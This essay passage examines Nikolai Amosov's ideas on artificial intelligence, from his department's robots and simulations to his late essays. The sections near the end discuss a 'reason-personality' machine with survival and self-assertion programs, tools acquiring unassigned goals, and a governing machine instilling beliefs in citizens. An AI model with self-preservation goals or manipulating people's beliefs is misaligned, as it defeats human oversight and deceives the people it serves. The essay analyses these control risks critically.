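The robots showed that neural networks could control a vehicle, but they were not evidence that a machine could copy the human mind, let alone exceed it. TAIR perceived and acted, but people gave it its destination, so it did not need feelings to choose one. MAVR had a separate block for decisions, which brings it a little nearer to the algorithm of intellect, but those decisions were about where to drive. By Amosov's own measure, the number of models and of high storeys, neither machine came close to a person, and probably not to a dog. MAVR was finished about fourteen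 years after Amosov made his prediction for the "nondistant future".

The robots alone are not a fair test of Amosov's ideas, because artificial intelligence was only part of his department's work. In the autobiography that opens his *Encyclopedia* (2002), he listed five lines of work: "mechanisms of Reason and Artificial Intelligence", the regulating systems of the body, psychology and models of personality, models of society, and the global problems of mankind. He was also still operating on hearts. A small Soviet department with so many interests could hardly have settled whether artificial intelligence would exceed human intellect.

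### The prediction from late 2026

More than fifty years later, machines exceed people in some kinds of intellectual work but still fall short in some open-ended research. Amosov's prediction had therefore partly come true by 2026, and the rest still could, because "ultimately" sets no deadline.

Amosov was wrong about the route, at least so far. Developers trained very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data instead of working out the algorithm of the human mind and copying it. The networks acquired most of their abilities in training. Nobody understands the mind's algorithm well enough to check whether any of these systems is isomorphic to it, so the part of the prediction that he gave a near date has not come true.

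Some of Amosov's ideas have counterparts in the new machines. Modern networks have many layers, and each works on the output of earlier ones, much as his storeys do. The design behind current language models uses a mechanism called attention to give some parts of the input more weight than others. Amosov thought a mind must pick one model and suppress the rest, but attention weighs many things at once and does not have to do this. His colleagues discovered the need for training with a cart he had not wanted them to build. That need turned out to be a better guide to how such machines would come about than the plan of copying the mind step by step.

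## 1990 to 2002: reason, society and control in the late essays

In the last twelve years of his life Amosov still believed that a machine could do everything a human mind does, but he no longer expected one soon. The fullest record of these years is his *Encyclopedia* of 2002, a collection of his popular books and articles that he cut, edited and added to. In the preface he promised not to cross out what he had written earlier, even where science had since advanced, because that would be dishonest. As a result, passages written at different times and in different moods sometimes disagree. The last main chapter sets out the ideas of "My World Outlook", an essay he wrote in 1992 and kept expanding. It appeared in the philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii*.

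Amosov's political views changed a good deal after he became a deputy in the new Soviet parliament in 1989. He gained access to secret statistics and banned books, and he concluded that socialism was less efficient than capitalism. Трахтенберг (2011), a doctor and close friend, recalled that Amosov admitted his convictions had changed in his book *Reason, Man, Society, the Future* (1994). His view of artificial intellect apparently stayed the same in the book. According to Трахтенберг's summary, Amosov held that a machine could reproduce a person's thoughts, consciousness and subconscious, will and, finally, creativity.

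Olena Lupalo, a sociology student who wrote about his life, also reports that he strongly believed in an artificial intelligence "of the highest rank" that would reproduce every function of the human intellect. She quotes from his essay "Credo", which his own bibliography dates to 1992 and which the magazine *Dialog* printed in 1994. His department had built heuristic models of the body, the person and society to help doctors, teachers, politicians and scientists. He did not think the department had succeeded much, but he complained that "there is no demand for real intelligence, and therefore there is no money".

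It is unclear what he meant by "real intelligence". The models he had just mentioned were aids to human thinking, and he then said that our mind is still lazy, so he may have been complaining about how little people wanted to think, with or without machines. Lupalo blames the authorities' lack of interest. The lack of money also had a simpler cause, since by Amosov's own account production in Ukraine fell by half after independence. His department broke up in the 1990s, and only the artificial intelligence group remained.

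### Defeats in the laboratory

Amosov's caution came partly from his department's failures, which he described frankly in the *Encyclopedia*. Before the robots, his colleagues had written a program for the BESM-6, a large Soviet computer, that simulated a network of 200 models joined by 2,000 links. The network controlled an imaginary creature that crossed a drawn maze to a given point, avoiding dangers, getting round obstacles, looking for food and resting. The program included feelings, conscious "thoughts", a subconscious and some learning.

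It worked, but Amosov called it a dead end. The computer had to recalculate the activity of every model in turn, and each step took five minutes of machine time. The department therefore turned to physical circuits, in which activity could move along many links at once. He wrote that this attempt also failed, because they could not build a large network. In 1983 Kussul proposed a neurocomputer, a machine designed to run neural networks, and Japanese researchers later joined the work. Its network of 8,000 elements and links could read texts in different handwritings. Amosov thought that this was only the first stage of perception and that developed reason was still very far away.

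Attention also posed a problem at larger scales. In the small programs, one central mechanism could check every model and choose which to strengthen, but Amosov now thought that no such centre could work with millions of models. He suggested that the brain does without one: a strongly excited group of neurons inhibits its neighbours, then becomes inhibited itself, and another group takes over. This revision of his theory removes one reason to doubt that his algorithm could work at a larger scale, but it was a hypothesis about brains, and he had no large machine on which to test it.

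The size of the brain shook Amosov most. He kept returning to the figure of 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand or more links. He gave the neuron count for the cortex, but it is closer to the usual estimate for the whole brain. He considered each neuron complicated enough to be a small reason in itself, and nobody had yet built one.

He then listed fourteen programs and mechanisms that human reason combines, among them changing priorities between needs, learning, several levels of consciousness, and fantasy. He thought programmers could write each of them separately, but that joining them all was "so far completely hopeless". He concluded that a universal algorithmic reason comparable to human reason was impossible, "at least in the foreseeable future".

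This conclusion holds only if people have to write and join all the parts themselves. Amosov knew of another way, which was to build a large network with a few basic structures, comparable to the brain stem, and then teach it and bring it up like a child. He called this fantasy because the tiny trainable elements it needed did not exist. He expected digital computers to do the higher-level thinking and neural networks to be useful mainly for recognition at the lowest level. Today's trained networks do higher-level work too, so the fourteen parts were less of an obstacle than he supposed.

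### "Undoubtedly", but without a date

At the end of his chapter on artificial intellect in the *Encyclopedia*, Amosov remarked that readers had perhaps noticed his enthusiasm fading for a machine "capable of overtaking man". But he had recently been cheered to learn that the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was on the internet and that a program was answering thousands of queries to it. He looked at the thirty volumes on his shelf, about 700 pages each, and imagined a machine searching them for thousands of people at once. He now thought that if people put as much effort into artificial intellect as into decoding the genome, they could perhaps reproduce a large part of his list.

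The search program is rather weak evidence about thinking, because finding an article is much easier than understanding it. But one of Amosov's worries was that computers had to do one thing at a time, and the program showed that they had become better at handling many things at once.

Amosov was more confident in the chapter on his world outlook. He wrote that the level of human reason was still very far off, but that it could be reached and "undoubtedly will be", though not by repeating biological structures. He thought the enormous speed of electronic elements could make up for the complexity of the living brain. This is compatible with his "impossible in the foreseeable future", since he could be certain of the outcome without expecting it soon. But it does mean he had dropped the "nondistant future" of his 1970s forecast.

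He gave no new date for artificial intellect, writing only that a very long road lay ahead, with creative reason as the main milestone. He did suggest "1–2 centuries" for the settlement of the universe and computer immortality, and then said he had better stop before he looked ridiculous.

He was also less direct than in the 1970s about machines exceeding people, though he still believed they would. His "undoubtedly" refers to reaching the human level. He thought a machine could be more reasonable than a person for limited purposes, because it would suffer less from the natural defects of reason. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that reason would be "boundless" in the world of future artificial intellects, and that human genius had already shown it could invent things anew and do better than nature. He still measured the power of reason by the number of its models and storeys, its level of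 consciousness and the variety of its criteria, so a boundless reason would have to exceed a human one.

In a television interview in January 1994, Natalia Bekhtereva, a leading Russian neurophysiologist whom Amosov had known well, doubted that neurons and nerve impulses alone produce thought. If she was right, copying their algorithm might not be enough to reproduce thought. Amosov wrote that she had surprised him but had not changed his mind. He added that physiologists had been unable to help cyberneticists build an algorithm of reason because they had no concept of one. This criticism of physiology did not address her doubt. His department's work answered it better, because it had reproduced at least some simple mental functions without anything immaterial.

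### Machines that work for themselves

Amosov thought that whether such machines would have goals of their own depended on which kind people built. In the *Encyclopedia* he distinguished a "reason-tool", which works for a master who sets its task, from a "reason-personality", which works "for itself" and has programs of self-assertion and survival. He preferred the word *intellekt* for the tool, and in his classification of machines he reserved *razum*, reason, for the personality. The two differ in purpose as well as ability, so a very capable machine could remain a tool.

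Amosov defined reason as an apparatus that uses models to control objects so as to reach the best result by some criterion. Both human and artificial intellects therefore need criteria. In people, the criteria are needs, and feelings show how well each need is met. As he put it, "Reason controls objects, and feelings control reason." For an artificial intellect, the people who order it would specify the main criteria in its assignment.

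The assignment would not be the only source, however. Amosov held that any reason has several sorts of needs. Some serve its own working, such as curiosity and what Pavlov called the reflexes of purpose and freedom. Reason creates others for itself, purely through self-organisation, and Amosov called these "arbitrary". He also admitted that the border between the tool and the personality is not very strict. Together, these points suggest that a sufficiently developed tool could acquire goals that nobody had assigned to it. He did not say so, but nothing in his theory seems to prevent it.

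### People as they are

Amosov wanted machines to help govern people because he doubted that people can change much. In June 1990 he published a questionnaire in *Literaturnaya Gazeta* and received more than 5,000 replies. He classed 500 of them as "expert"; these came from psychologists, doctors, sociologists, philosophers and teachers. According to his summary, the replies showed that upbringing, including religion and ideology, can change inborn needs by about 25 percent, and that egoism is twenty times stronger than altruism.

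These numbers are his opinions about human nature, not measurements, and elsewhere in the same book he put kindness only two or three times below egoism. His general view, which does not depend on the exact ratio, was that biology sets a "corridor" for behaviour and for the development of society, and that beliefs can move people only within it. In a line from "Credo", quoted in a centenary article in the Kiev journal Світогляд (2013), he wrote that happiness depends on whether people can find compromises between reason and biology.

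This made him doubt that people could manage the planet by themselves. The *Encyclopedia* lists three general problems for reason: a happy life for the individual, the best ideology for the state, and a future for mankind on Earth. He wrote that natural reason "alone" does not seem able to solve them.

### From adviser to manager

He did not expect machines to end human work soon. He thought that by about 2050 they would in theory be able to do almost everything, but that there would be too little time and money to introduce them everywhere. In the poorest countries, people would remain cheaper than machines for a long time. People would still work mainly out of need and for property and status, and to a small extent out of interest and sympathy. He did want automation to take over monotonous jobs, because education makes people want variety, which assembly-line work lacks.

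Amosov described in detail how a computer could help a doctor make a diagnosis. The doctor questions the patient and enters the answers, and the computer gives possible diagnoses with their probabilities and recommends tests to decide between them. The results go back into the computer, and the cycle repeats until the diagnosis is probable enough to justify treatment. The required probability depends on how dangerous the illness is and how hard it is to treat, so someone with a cold does not need every organ examined. Amosov thought it unlikely that people could entrust treatment itself to a machine in the near future, and even less likely that they could entrust it with raising a child or running a state, where the "object" is creative and the data are poor.

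In the longer term, Amosov wrote, artificial intellect would rise from monitor and adviser to manager. He thought states should be governed jointly by scientists with research machines and scientist-politicians with machines for day-to-day decisions. He imagined any realist, whether scientist or politician, replying that he had heard such "technocratic ravings" before, and answered only that progress was going fast. He also suggested that artificial intellect might take over many functions of society's reason, provide for citizens' needs, and instil new beliefs in them to soften their egoism.

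### Who would be in charge

The adviser he described is fairly easy to control. It stops at set points, where the operator can add conditions, and a person carries out the decision. Amosov allowed an exception for emergencies when nobody is at hand. His example was the implanted device that detects a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm and gives a shock by itself. Doctors can accept this because they chose the device's one purpose and have tested its one action.

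A machine that manages a society has neither of these safeguards. Its purposes conflict, as Amosov had known since the 1960s, and people cannot test all its actions beforehand. The proposal about beliefs makes this worse, because if the machine shapes what citizens want, their approval is no longer good evidence that it is governing well. Amosov saw part of the difficulty. He wrote in the *Encyclopedia* that the strict management of people, which he thought mankind's survival required, is hard to reconcile with personal freedom, but his concern there was control over people rather than over the machine.

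Amosov's account of what restrains human reason is more useful for understanding how to control AI than anything he wrote directly about machines. He named three restraints: bodily needs, which return people's attention to practical reality; inherited limits on memory and ability; and the habits society instills through upbringing. A powerful artificial reason would lack the first two unless its designers supplied substitutes. Without them, it would be restrained only by upbringing, which he estimated changes people by just a quarter.

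This estimate could support Amosov's position, since designers who build the right needs into a machine might expect them to last as inborn human needs do. Human needs resist change because they are fixed in the body, however, and a machine's needs would have to be fixed in some comparable way. Even then, the machine would still have the arbitrary needs that reason creates for itself. Amosov said in 1968 that self-learning can be regulated, but his chapter on artificial intellect still gives no method for regulating a reason-personality.

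His definition of what is reasonable creates a further difficulty. He held that any reason looks unreasonable to another reason, even a less powerful one, that has different criteria. People who disagreed with a managing machine would therefore find it hard to tell whether it had understood something they had missed or had begun to pursue a different goal. A doctor can at least check advice against what happens to the patient, but the results for a whole society may come decades later, and people would still have to agree on which results are good.

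Amosov wrote that the results of artificial intellect for "human" civilisation (the quotation marks are his) were not at all clear. He asked whether the prospect of eugenics combined with artificial intellect was tempting or frightening, and left the question open. He was more definite about civilisations beyond the Earth that have no people in them, where nobody would need to keep control. He thought a managing and even creative reason would be necessary for them.
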